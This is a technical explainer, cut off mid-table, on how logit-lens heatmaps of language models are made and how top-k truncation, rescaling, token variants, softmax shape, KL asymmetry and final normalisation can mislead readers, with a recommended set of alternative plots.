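# How top-k plots and readout choices can mislead in logit-lens studies

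## How a layer-by-layer token heatmap is made

A language model predicts the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers. It normally converts only the last layer's output into a ranked list of candidate words. The logit lens, named in a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, applies the same conversion to the outputs of earlier layers, which gives a ranked list for every layer. Researchers usually show the results as a heatmap with one row per layer and one column per word of the text. Each cell contains the most probable word and is coloured by that word's probability.

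### From text to a prediction

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Models split text differently, and one name can take several tokens. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens.

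The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an output and adds it to this vector. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Layers use it to pass information to one another, but it does no processing of its own. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

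A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token prompt therefore produces a grid of 340 hidden states, and the heatmap shows this grid.

To predict the token after a given position, the model takes the last hidden state at that position and applies the final normalisation, a LayerNorm or RMSNorm that brings the vector to a standard scale. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model does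 this at every position, so a ten-token prompt yields ten predictions.

### Stopping the sum early

Since layers only ever add to the residual stream, the last hidden state of a 34-layer model equals the hidden state after layer 20 plus fourteen further additions:

h_34 = h_20 + u_21 + u_22 + … + u_34

Here u_21 stands for whatever layer 21 adds, and so on. The model's real prediction is softmax(W_U norm(h_34)), where "norm" is the final normalisation. The logit lens at layer 20 drops the fourteen additions and computes softmax(W_U norm(h_20)). For any hidden state h, the formula is

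softmax(W_U norm(h))

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula this way and points out that it amounts to assuming that the remaining layers contribute zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the same derivation. The lens thus shows what the model would predict if every later layer added nothing. In a real run, all of those layers add something, and training doesn't prepare the earlier layers to be read this way. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, warns that lens output can be poorly calibrated for this reason, especially in early layers, and restricts its analysis to the last ten layers.

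In a small example from *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) gave the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" to Pythia-70M, an open model with only six layers. The table has a column for each of the last three input tokens, and each cell shows the top token at that position.

| | the | city | of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | capital | of | Tokyo |
| Layer 5 | largest | centre | Tokyo |
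| Layer 4 | largest | of | capital |
| Layer 3 | world | wide | business |
| Layer 2 | same | wide | producing |
| Layer 1 | same | scape | such |

In the top row of the right-hand column, the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of only 0.082. More than nine-tenths of the probability lies on tokens that the grid doesn't print. Read from the bottom, the column still looks like a train of thought that moves from filler to the topic to the answer.

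### Rank, top-k and KL divergence

Sorting the whole vocabulary by score gives each token a rank, with 1 for the highest. In one of Lincroft and colleagues' examples, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 hidden state at the token "Tower". A heatmap that prints only the top token would show "France" in that cell.

The top-k is the set of the k highest-ranked tokens. In the same cell, the top-3 includes "Paris" but the top-1 does not. Plots often use k = 10, which leaves out a token ranked 11th just as it does one ranked 50,000th.

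KL divergence compares two whole probability distributions. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q), measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Suppose there are only two tokens. The final layer gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and an earlier layer gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With the final layer as P, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6), or about 0.48 bits. With the earlier layer as P, it is about 0.55 bits. Because the measure is asymmetric, anyone who plots it has to state which distribution is P.

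### The 2020 study of GPT-2

nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, worked with the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. The text was a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, in two plots of ten tokens each. Layers ran up the vertical axis, numbered from 0 to 47, and to save space the plots skipped every other one. Input tokens stood along the bottom and the correct next tokens along the top, with an asterisk wherever the model's own top guess was right. Each cell held the top guess at that layer. The colour gave the logit of that guess, and an outline marked the cells whose guess matched the final one.

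The guesses tended to improve with depth. The post describes a progression from "nonsense" in some very early layers, through "shallow guesses" of the right part of speech or register, to "better guesses", though it notes that some phases are sometimes absent. After "an aut", for instance, the guess at a middle layer was "oreceptor", and the final guess was the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final guess was a comma, but the real text had "billion". A second set of plots coloured each cell by the rank of the model's eventual top guess. By the middle layers, that guess usually ranked near the top, even where another token ranked first. A third set used KL divergence.

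nostalgebraist was careful about what the pictures left out. The post calls the top-1 view "a reductive window on the full distributions", and says the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it". One of its own examples bears this out. The prompt used the word "plasma" in one sentence and then repeated the same phrasing, so that the obvious continuation was "plasma" again. The model got this right, yet the word reached a high rank only in the very last layers. Since the model could copy the word, it must have kept some record of it all along, in a form that the lens did not pick up at that position. A later addendum plotted the rank of the *input* token at the first "plasma" in the text, and there the word stayed well preserved through the layers.

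Why should the output step make any sense of a middle layer? One can imagine a model that does exactly the same computation but rotates its vectors in some arbitrary way at each layer. It would lose no information, and the lens would return gibberish. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 is not like that:

- Residual connections pass each hidden state on unchanged apart from what the layer adds, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use from layer to layer.
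- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, makes many small changes cheaper than one big one. The penalty grows with the square of a weight, so one change of size 4 costs 16 and four changes of size 1 cost 4 in total.

This account is plausible, but it predicts a more gradual change than the post found. nostalgebraist expected the layers to shift gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output. In the plots, the resemblance to the input mostly disappeared after the first layer. Both reasons also describe tendencies that can vary in strength, and the method fails on some other models.

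A reader later pointed out in the comments that a paper on BERT, an earlier Google language model, had used essentially the same technique some months before.

### Three decisions behind every plot

Drawing a layerwise heatmap requires choosing which hidden state to read, which readout to apply to it, and which part of the result to plot. Each choice can change the heatmap, but papers often report only some of them.

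Researchers can read the residual stream at more than one point in each layer, because attention and the MLP each add to it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, reads it just before attention and again just before the MLP. nostalgebraist read each layer's output after part of a normalisation step. The widely used Hugging Face Transformers library returns a list of hidden states, and users may not notice that only the last one has already gone through the final normalisation. Applying the logit lens to that list normalises the last state twice, which Okada and colleagues found caused errors of up to 0.59 in the logits. They instead record the raw output of each layer and check that the top row of the grid reproduces the model's own logits.

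Rows and columns can also represent things other than layers and words. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the positions hold pieces of an image. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies looped models, which run the same layers several times, and takes a reading after each pass.

The readout is everything between the hidden state and the tokens on the plot. The logit lens is the simplest readout, since it uses only parts the model already has. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens first applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) to the hidden state. Each layer has its own map, trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final output. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, multiplies the hidden state by a matrix J, the average first-order effect of that layer on the final hidden states. The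 formula becomes softmax(W_U norm(Jh)). Some studies now report two readouts side by side, as *Silent Dissent* (2026) does for models that give in to a majority opinion.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Jacobian lens, applies both that lens and the logit lens to Gemma-3-4b-pt with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Under the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. Under the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top token from layer 22 to 24. Both plots use the same model and prompt, and therefore the same hidden states, so the difference of several layers comes entirely from the readout.

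The last step is to choose what to draw, since the readout scores every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands per cell, and a plot has room for very few. According to Lincroft and colleagues, a cell conventionally shows the top token and one number, which may be its probability, its rank or the entropy of the distribution (a measure of how spread out it is). *J-Space* instead prints the top eight tokens per layer and colours them by how far their logits fall below the highest. Zahedi and colleagues' viewer can also shade every cell by the rank of one word that the user picks. Their example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which they read with the Jacobian lens. At the Dallas position, "Texas" ranks highly from layer 6 on, but "Dallas" is the top word until "Texas" replaces it at layer 28. Someone could therefore say that "Texas" appears at layer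 6 or at layer 28, depending on whether they look at its rank or at the top word.

### Reading a change between rows

People draw these plots mostly to find out at which layer something happens inside a model. They usually infer that a change between two rows of the plot reflects a change in what the model computes. For example, if the answer first appears at layer 25, they conclude that the model computes it at that layer.

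Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, make this kind of inference about multiple-choice questions. They use the logit lens to rank the four answer letters against one another at each layer, and track the letter that the model finally picks. In a 36-layer Qwen model, on one set of science questions, that letter's average rank goes from 2.31 just before layer 25 to 1.04 at layer 25. They conclude that the model commits to its answer at layer 25. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), on why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, makes a similar inference from a flat stretch, in which the target word's probability stays near zero through layer 21. The paper takes this to mean that the model has not yet "decided".

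The inference may be right in both cases, but the plots don't establish it. The logit lens applies the same function to every row, so a different row means a different hidden state, but this shows little because nearly every layer changes the hidden state somehow. The Qwen model might settle on an answer at layer 25, or it might settle on one earlier and store it in a form that barely affects W_U's output until layer 25 converts it into a letter. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. This gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal list as a limitation that they tracked only the letters A to D, when a middle layer might favour "b" or "second" for the same option.

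A tuned or Jacobian lens uses a different map at each layer, so two rows of the heatmap can differ partly because their maps differ.

Belrose and colleagues reject reading the rows as a belief that the model updates on new evidence, because the logit lens predictably favours certain tokens. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens to answer a narrower question, which is how close each layer's residual stream is to a state from which the answer can be read out directly. The formula comes very close to measuring this. Determining whether the model already had the answer in some other form requires evidence from outside the plot.

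## What a top-ten plot leaves out, and what to draw instead

A plot of the ten most probable tokens at each layer leaves out 50,247 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The ten may hold very little of the probability, the token of interest may rank just below tenth, and one word may take up several places under different spellings. The plot can mislead even about a token that stays in the top ten, because the token's probability may jump between two layers while its logit rises at a constant rate.

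### How much probability the ten tokens hold

Suppose the top ten tokens hold 8% of the probability in one cell and 90% in another. A plot that prints only the tokens in order can make the two cells look identical, even though 92% of the probability in the first is on other tokens.

Some plots also rescale the ten probabilities to add up to 100%. In the first cell, where the ten add up to 8%, a token with a probability of 2% is then shown at 25%. A token with a probability of 22.5% in the second cell, where the ten add up to 90%, is also shown at 25%, so readers can't see the difference between the two tokens in the rescaled plot.

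The same problem comes up in distillation, where engineers train a "student" model to match the output probabilities of a "teacher" model. Storing the teacher's whole distribution takes a lot of space, so they often keep only the top k tokens. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes two standard ways to treat the rest, which are to rescale the kept probabilities to sum to 1 or to group all the other tokens into a single "tail bucket". If the 90% cell is the final output, the 8% cell is a middle layer, and both contain the same ten tokens in the same proportions, the KL divergence between the cells is zero after rescaling. With a tail bucket, it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.08) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.92), or about 2.8 bits.

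Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that a rescaled comparison depends only on the odds among the kept tokens. They also found that reconstructing the full distribution requires keeping one more token than there are values in a hidden state. The unembedding computes every logit from those values, and k tokens give only k − 1 independent differences between logits. A model with 2,560 values in each hidden state would need 2,561 tokens.

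A tail bucket loses less, but it still underestimates KL divergence and entropy. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that values computed this way can never exceed the true ones, because merging tokens hides any differences among them. The paper finds that the bucket holds at most 1% of the probability when k is 100, but that figure is for the final outputs of modern models, and the distributions at earlier layers can be much flatter.

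Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give some evidence of how much worse truncation is in early layers. They trained lenses to match GPT-2 Small's final output and scored them by KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. In the first four layers, lenses trained on the full distribution averaged 1.02, while those trained on the rescaled top 512 tokens averaged 1.63. At the last layer, the scores were 0.043 and 0.050. Rescaling let the early lenses put probability on tokens outside the 512 without penalty. The experiment concerns training, but a plot that rescales its top tokens also ignores the rest of the distribution.

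A plotting tool can also make it hard to know whether it rescales. Wang (2025), in *LogitLens4LLMs*, presents a toolkit that draws logit-lens heatmaps for models such as Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. The paper gives the value of a cell as

H_ij = (1/Z) × Σ 1(token_k ∈ T_j) × p(token_k), summed over k = 1 to K

Here i is the layer, j is the column's token, and T_j is the set of the top K predicted tokens. The term 1(…) equals 1 for tokens in that set and 0 for all others, so only the top K tokens count. The paper calls Z "a normalization constant" but doesn't define it. If Z is 1, the formula gives the total probability of the top K, which would be 0.08 and 0.90 for the two cells above. If Z is that total, every cell equals 1. If Z is the largest value in the plot, colours from two plots aren't comparable.

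Even with Z = 1, very different cells can have the same value. Ten tokens at 9% each add up to 90%, and so do one token at 81% and nine at 1% each. Anyone who uses the toolkit should check its code to see what the colour represents.

### Tokens just below the cut-off

A top-ten plot doesn't show a token's climb from rank 4,000 to rank 11. If the token then moves up one more place, its rise looks sudden on the plot.

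A top-ten plot can leave out almost all of a token's rise. Suppose that the logits of 50,000 tokens follow a bell curve. A token's logit then has to rise by about 2.1 standard deviations to move the token from rank 4,000 to rank 11, but by less than 0.03 to move it from rank 11 to rank 10, where it first appears in the plot.

Storing only ten tokens causes the same problem. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal extended their work on multiple-choice questions to maths problems with free-form answers. They kept the ten most likely tokens at each layer, partly to see how the rank of the generated token changes with depth, but its rank is missing at any layer where it falls below tenth place. Lincroft and colleagues warn more generally that information a model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

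A study of the Italian-English model Minerva-7B shows how a cut-off can change a conclusion. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) gave the model 125 prompts containing a false claim, such as one asking for the number of inhabitants of "London, capital of France". The model answered wrongly on 29 prompts. For these, Davide and Collovà classed the truth as present inside the model but suppressed if the true name ranked in the top ten at any layer from 19 to 29.

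The verdict was "suppressed" for 25 of the 29 prompts with the Jacobian lens and for 21 with the logit lens. In the four prompts where the verdict changed, the true name ranked 8 or 9 with the Jacobian lens and 17 to 21 with the logit lens. A shift of about ten places in a vocabulary of 51,200 tokens was enough to change "suppressed" to "not represented".

The four disagreements also depend on the cut-off of 10. All four names would fail under both lenses with a cut-off of 7 and pass under both with a cut-off of 21. Davide and Collovà tried other cut-offs for the Jacobian lens and counted 5 suppressed cases when the name had to rank first, 20 with a cut-off of 5, and 25 with a cut-off of 10 or 25. They describe the count as stable from 5 onwards, yet a fifth of their cases appear only when the cut-off rises from 5 to 10. Checking eleven layers also gives any token more chances to land in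 the top ten by luck.

The difference between the lenses is not statistically significant. If neither lens were better, all four disagreements would favor the same lens with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, as Davide and Collovà acknowledge. The Jacobian lens found more cases in each of the four depth ranges they compared, but in the first third of the model each lens found cases that the other missed, six for the Jacobian lens and four for the logit lens.

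### One word under several spellings

Vocabularies usually contain several tokens for one common word, such as "Paris" with a space in front, "Paris" without one, "paris" and "PARIS". If these four tokens each have a probability of 6%, the word has 24% in total. But if "London" has a single token at 10%, a plot of the top token would show only "London".

Such duplicates are common. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, linked tokens in six open models when their input vectors were similar enough. Between 26% and 42% of the links joined tokens that differed only in capital letters or surrounding spaces. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, counted about 10 to 13 variants of "yes" and "no" among the tokens of the models they studied. For a yes-or-no question, variants of these two words could therefore fill a top-ten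 list. In a multilingual model, translations of the answer may also take places.

The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all of a word's variants before truncating and ranking, since some variants may lie below the cut-off. Every word in the comparison needs the same treatment, or the merged words get an unfair advantage. Four variants with equal logits, once merged, count as much as one token whose logit is 1.39 higher. When a word is several tokens long, deciding which first tokens to count also takes some judgement. *Semantic Gravity Wells* uses the word's first token, which may also begin other words.

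### Why a steady rise looks like a jump

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in which all tokens but one have a logit of 0. If the remaining token has logit z, its probability is

p = e^z / (e^z + 49,999)

If its logit now rises by 2 at every layer, from 4 to 14, its probability is 0.1%, 0.8%, 5.6%, 31%, 77% and 96%. On a linear axis from 0 to 100%, the first three points lie almost flat along the bottom, then the curve rises steeply. Every layer added the same amount to the logit, but the plot makes it look as if the answer emerged around the fourth or fifth layer.

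The softmax produces this shape because adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against all the others by e², or about 7.4. While the token's probability is small, it grows by nearly the same factor, so the absolute gains keep increasing until the probability approaches 100% and has to level off.

The position of the apparent jump also depends on the rest of the vocabulary. In this example, the token reaches 50% at a logit of 10.8, the natural logarithm of the number of other tokens (49,999). With 250,000 tokens in the vocabulary, it would need a logit of 12.4, which it would reach almost a full layer later.

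A different scale solves the problem. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal z − 10.8 in this example, so they form a straight line.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability curves separate after a flat stretch that ends at layer 21, and the paper calls layers 22 to 27 "critical". But a logit can rise a lot while the probability stays near zero, so something relevant may have happened in the earlier layers. Log-odds curves could show whether the groups of prompts had begun to separate there.

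Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal define their decision layer as the one where the average rank of the chosen letter improves most steeply. This rule picks out a layer even when the rank improves gradually. Their accuracy results are stronger evidence. On one set of common-sense questions, the correct letter ranked first among the four for 26% of questions just before the Qwen model's decision layer and for 87% at that layer. Accuracy also has a threshold, because a letter either ranks first or doesn't. But if the logits had risen steadily, 100 different questions would probably have crossed the threshold at different layers, unless their margins were very similar. The result therefore suggests that the letters' scores change sharply at this layer. The change was less complete in Llama, where accuracy rose from 24% to 63% at the decision layer and reached 80% by the end.

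### Other quantities to plot

Researchers can plot several other quantities instead of the top ten. The table shows some of them for the example with the steadily rising logit, treating the bottom row as the model's final output.

| Logit | Probability | Rank | Outside top ten | Entropy (bits) | KL with final output as P (bits) | KL with layer as P (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1% | 1 | 99.9% | 15.6 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
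| 6 | 0.8% | 1 | 99.2% | 15.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1 | 94.4% | 15.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 31% | 1 | 69% | 11.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 77% | 1 | 23% | 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 14 | 96% | 1 | 4% | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

All six rows describe the same process. Nothing seems to happen when it is measured by rank, but it seems to change suddenly towards the end when measured by entropy. Even the two versions of the KL divergence give curves with different shapes.

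**The rank of a token chosen in advance** can be plotted at every layer, including those where the token falls outside the top ten. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tracks the ranks of six words, including "911", "ambulance" and "danger", through all 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B when the model is given descriptions of medical emergencies. It compares 65 emergencies that the model recognised with 79 that it missed. Choosing the words beforehand prevents researchers from searching the grid for a word that fits their story, but they may miss a synonym that isn't on the list. The paper also identifies the layers where the two groups differed most as critical, but some layer will always differ most, even if the differences are due to chance.

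Ranks don't show how far apart tokens are. In the table, the token ranks first with a probability of 0.1%. In the middle of the ranking, where many tokens have similar logits, a small change in a token's logit can change its rank a lot. If 50,000 logits follow a bell curve, moving from the average to one standard deviation above it lifts a token from about rank 25,000 to rank 7,900. A logarithmic axis keeps such moves from dominating the plot. A colour scale can also reintroduce the cut-off. In *interpreting GPT*, the scale for the rank of the final guess stopped at 100, so ranks of 101 and 50,000 had the same colour.

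**Logit difference.** Subtracting one token's logit from another's gives the logarithm of the odds between them. A difference of 2 means that one token is 7.4 times as probable as the other, regardless of the other tokens' logits. The measure rises in equal steps in the example above, and it works well when there are two clear candidates. Davide and Collovà used a version of it to see whether Minerva leaned towards complying with a risky request or towards caution, subtracting the highest logit in a list of cautious words from the highest logit in a list of compliant words.

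A logit difference can be large even when both candidates are far from the top. For example, a token at rank 9,000 can have a much higher logit than one at rank 30,000. Similarly, the highest-ranked of four answer letters may be far from the top of the full vocabulary. The difference can also grow because the other token's logit falls, so it helps to plot both tokens' ranks alongside it. When each side of the difference is the maximum over a list of words, the word that sets the maximum may change from layer to layer.

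**Entropy and the probability outside the top ten** show how concentrated the distribution is, but not which token it favours. Both are low for a layer that puts 95% on a meaningless fragment. They can also differ from each other. If ten tokens have 9% each, only 10% of the probability lies outside the top ten, but entropy is much higher than in the first example because no token is a clear favourite.

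Entropy has to be computed over the whole vocabulary. Hu computed it at each layer over only the top 256 tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. He found that it falls in the middle layers, before the top token settles, and suggests that the distribution first becomes concentrated and the model then commits to a token. Rescaling might partly explain why entropy falls first. In the example above, when the logit is 8, the leading token has a probability of 5.6% over the full vocabulary but 92% among the top 256. The full entropy is 15.0 bits, while the truncated entropy is only 1.0. The truncated entropy would therefore fall most of the way before the full entropy had fallen much. The size of this effect in Hu's models depends on how much probability lay outside the top 256 tokens in the middle layers.

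**KL divergence** compares a layer's distribution with the final output across every token and gives a single number. The result depends on which distribution is P. In the table, the divergence drops by between 2 and 3 bits in each of the first three steps when the final output is P, but hardly changes at first and then falls quickly when the layer is P. Hu uses the layer as P, and nostalgebraist's main plots use the final output.

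Hu computes the divergence over tokens in the top 256 of either distribution. If a token is missing from one of the lists, he sets its probability there to 10⁻⁹ before rescaling. If the true value was 10⁻⁶, this makes the ratio of the two probabilities a thousand times too large, which adds about 10 bits multiplied by the share of the layer's probability on such tokens.

A KL divergence also can't show which tokens differ. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), a study of models that reason with blends of tokens, therefore computes it alongside the share of top-ten tokens that two distributions have in common. Overlap alone can mislead too, because in a nearly flat distribution, tiny changes in probability can replace all ten tokens while the KL divergence stays close to zero.

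### The jump that nostalgebraist took back

The original logit-lens post contains a good example of how KL divergence can mislead. In one set of plots, nostalgebraist coloured the cells by KL divergence, with the final output as P, and added a row for the input, meaning the token vectors before the first layer. The divergence was very large in the input row, much smaller after the first layer, and then decreased smoothly. Nostalgebraist took this to mean that the distribution jumps away from the input and then converges gradually on the output.

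A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that these plots are incomplete because KL divergence isn't a distance. It is asymmetric and breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route can't be longer than a detour. In an addendum, nostalgebraist accepted the objection and called the picture of a jump followed by smooth convergence "misleading".

The divergence between the final output and the readout can drop sharply from the input to the first layer even when those two distributions are close to each other. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and the input row gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the first layer 0.1 and 0.9, and the final output 0.5 and 0.5. With the final output as P, the divergence is 2.33 bits for the input and 0.74 bits for the first layer, a drop of 1.59 bits. With the input as P, the divergence between the input and the first layer is only 0.10 bits.

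The input row in GPT-2 is an extreme case of this. Its readout puts almost all the probability on the input token and almost none on the words that are likely in the final output. The formula divides by these tiny probabilities, so the result is huge.

Gurkenglas and another commenter, algon33, suggested measuring everything against the input. When nostalgebraist did so, the first layer was still followed by a fast change, but a far smaller one. The divergence stayed below 30, the top of the colour scale, whereas the earlier measure had gone well past 30 and the plot had cut it off. In the addendum's rank plots, the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,000 tokens. The early layers therefore kept more of the input in readable form than the first plots suggested.

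### How much information a few logits hold

Fedzechkina and colleagues found in *What do your logits know?* that a short list of logits can still contain a surprising amount of information. They showed pictures to three models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict other facts about the picture from the model's internal states or from its final logits.

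For Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the tests was to predict which of eight colours the object had. Guessing gives about 12%.

| What the probe could see | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|
| Top 2 final logits | 14% |
| All variants of "yes" and "no" (about 10–13 logits) | 36% |
| Top 30–40 final logits | 84% |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85% |

Some questions mentioned the colour, as in "is there a blue cylinder?", which made the task easier. But the probes could also predict properties that the question left out. Information about other objects in the picture was harder to recover. When predicting how many there were, a probe was off by 1.5 on average using the top 30–40 logits, and by 0.6 using the hidden state.

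Probes on a few dozen logits nearly matched the hidden state on colour, but they had advantages that a reader of a top-ten heatmap doesn't have. They used exact values, and they learned from thousands of examples what small differences in those values meant. They were also given the same tokens' logits every time, because Fedzechkina and colleagues selected the tokens with the highest logits anywhere in the training data, whereas a heatmap selects tokens separately for each cell.

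One of their other tests is closer to a heatmap. They kept only the 20 highest logits for each answer and set the rest to the lowest of those 20. Colour accuracy then fell to between 37% and 48%, depending on how many tokens the probe covered. Evidently, it matters a great deal to know a particular token's value even when that token ranks low.

Following a token through the layers helps too. A probe given the final logits of the top two tokens was 14% accurate, while one given their tuned-lens values at every layer was 62% accurate. A plot of two chosen tokens across the layers may therefore keep information that neither token's final score contains. However, a probe shows only that information is available, and the model may not use it.

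### The order in which the top tokens settle

The places in a top-ten list are not equally stable. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) say that the top token saturates at the layer after which it no longer changes, and they define saturation for the lower places in the same way. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, on 60,000 tokens of news text and found that, on average, first place saturated before second, second before third, and so on down to fifth.

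The order is far from strict. They measured it with a version of Kendall's tau that counts ties as wrong, where 1 means perfect order and −1 means every pair is in the wrong order. The average was 0.187, which means that about 59% of pairs were in the expected order. Shuffling the layers a thousand times never produced a value this high, so this modest tendency is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works on one rank at a time and flips an internal switch when it has finished. But they found the same tendency, though weaker (tau was 0.082), in a GPT2-XL with random weights, which has no answer to decide on. They take this as a sign that the order is built into the architecture. The spacing of the logits may also offer a simpler explanation. If logits roughly follow a bell curve, the gaps between neighbouring tokens tend to be widest at the top,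 so a small change can swap the fifth and sixth tokens more easily than the first and second.

They also tried to trigger the supposed switch. They took a hidden state from a position where the top token had already settled and copied it into a position that would end with the same top token but settle on it later. The second position then often settled immediately. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copied state already ranked that token first.

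The depth at which a token settles seems to carry some information. When GPT2-XL's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right 32% of the time if the second choice had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it settled only in the last layer. Easier text could explain part of this difference.

The paper appeared in October 2024 and then at the 2025 ICML conference. Some later work is relevant but does not repeat the full test. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that the model's chosen answer letter was more stable than the other three after the decision layer. Hu measured when the top token settles in six newer models, but relied on the 2024 paper for the order in which the lower ranks settle. In five of the six models, more than half of the top tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers.

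Late settling limits how far the 2024 result applies. Lioubashevski and colleagues considered only tokens whose first place had settled by 85% of the model's depth, to leave enough layers for the other places to settle. In Hu's data for gpt-oss-20B, the median depth at which first place settled was 87%, so this rule would exclude at least half of the tokens.

The lower places in a top-ten plot tend to keep changing, so a token's movement between sixth and ninth place is weak evidence of a meaningful change in the model's prediction.

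### A recommended set of panels

No single quantity avoids all of these problems, but a few panels with the same layer axis can make up for one another's weaknesses. A good set for one prompt would be:

- A grid of the top tokens, with their true probabilities and the total probability of the printed tokens in each cell. If the grid merges spellings, the caption should list which ones.
- The rank of the answer and of a few other words, on a logarithmic axis that covers the whole vocabulary. The researcher should choose the words before looking at the grid, and include at least one that has nothing to do with the prompt.
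- The log-odds of the answer, together with its logit difference from the main competitor. These curves can show whether an apparent jump in probability comes from a steady rise.
- The entropy over the whole vocabulary, next to the probability outside the top ten.
- The KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, with a label that states which distribution is P and whether the unit is bits or nats. If the colour scale stops at some value, the caption should give the true maximum.

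If a conclusion depends on whether a token is in the top ten, the paper should also report results for cut-offs of 5 and 25. With those results, the Minerva study would have shown directly how the gap between its two lenses changed with the cut-off.

Many readers will find curves for a single position easier to follow than another heatmap. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop on the logit lens for 13 philosophy graduate students, and ten said they were at most slightly familiar with heatmaps. Several asked for a more direct, token-by-token view of the layers. In the tool that followed, clicking on a cell opens its ranked list of tokens, so the grid can stay simple.

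All of these panels can come from one run of the model if the researcher saves the full logits. For ten positions in a 48-layer GPT-2, the logits are about 24 million numbers, which take up 96 megabytes at four bytes each.

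## How the normalisation step changes the tokens shown

Every panel in that set depends on the final normalisation. This step can change which token ranks first. In some models, it also adds the same preference for common words to every cell of the plot.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which has four steps. It subtracts the mean of the hidden state's values, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each value by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. For the value at coordinate i:

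LayerNorm(h)_i = g_i × (h_i − m) / s + b_i

The mean m and standard deviation s come from the hidden state, so they differ from cell to cell. The gains g and offsets b stay the same after training.

Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which has no mean and no offset:

RMSNorm(h)_i = g_i × h_i / r

Here r is the root mean square (the square root of the average squared value). Both s and r measure how large the values are. Below, "spread" means whichever of the two the model uses.

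The unembedding then compares the result with each token's direction, which is that token's row of W_U. If w_ti is the value at coordinate i in the direction of token t, LayerNorm gives

logit_t = (1/s) × Σ w_ti g_i (h_i − m) + Σ w_ti b_i

The first sum depends on the hidden state. The second depends only on the token.

### What each part does to the ranking

**Dividing by the spread** changes probabilities but not ranks, as long as there is no offset or output bias. If the spread doubles and nothing else changes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top token's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The differences between logits also halve, so a logit difference can fall just because a layer wrote something large and unrelated into the residual stream.

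**The gain** can change the ranking because it gives some coordinates more weight than others. Take a hidden state of (1, 2), with direction (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B. The spread r is about 1.58, and RMSNorm gives these logits:

| Gain | Logit of A | Logit of B | Top token | Its probability |
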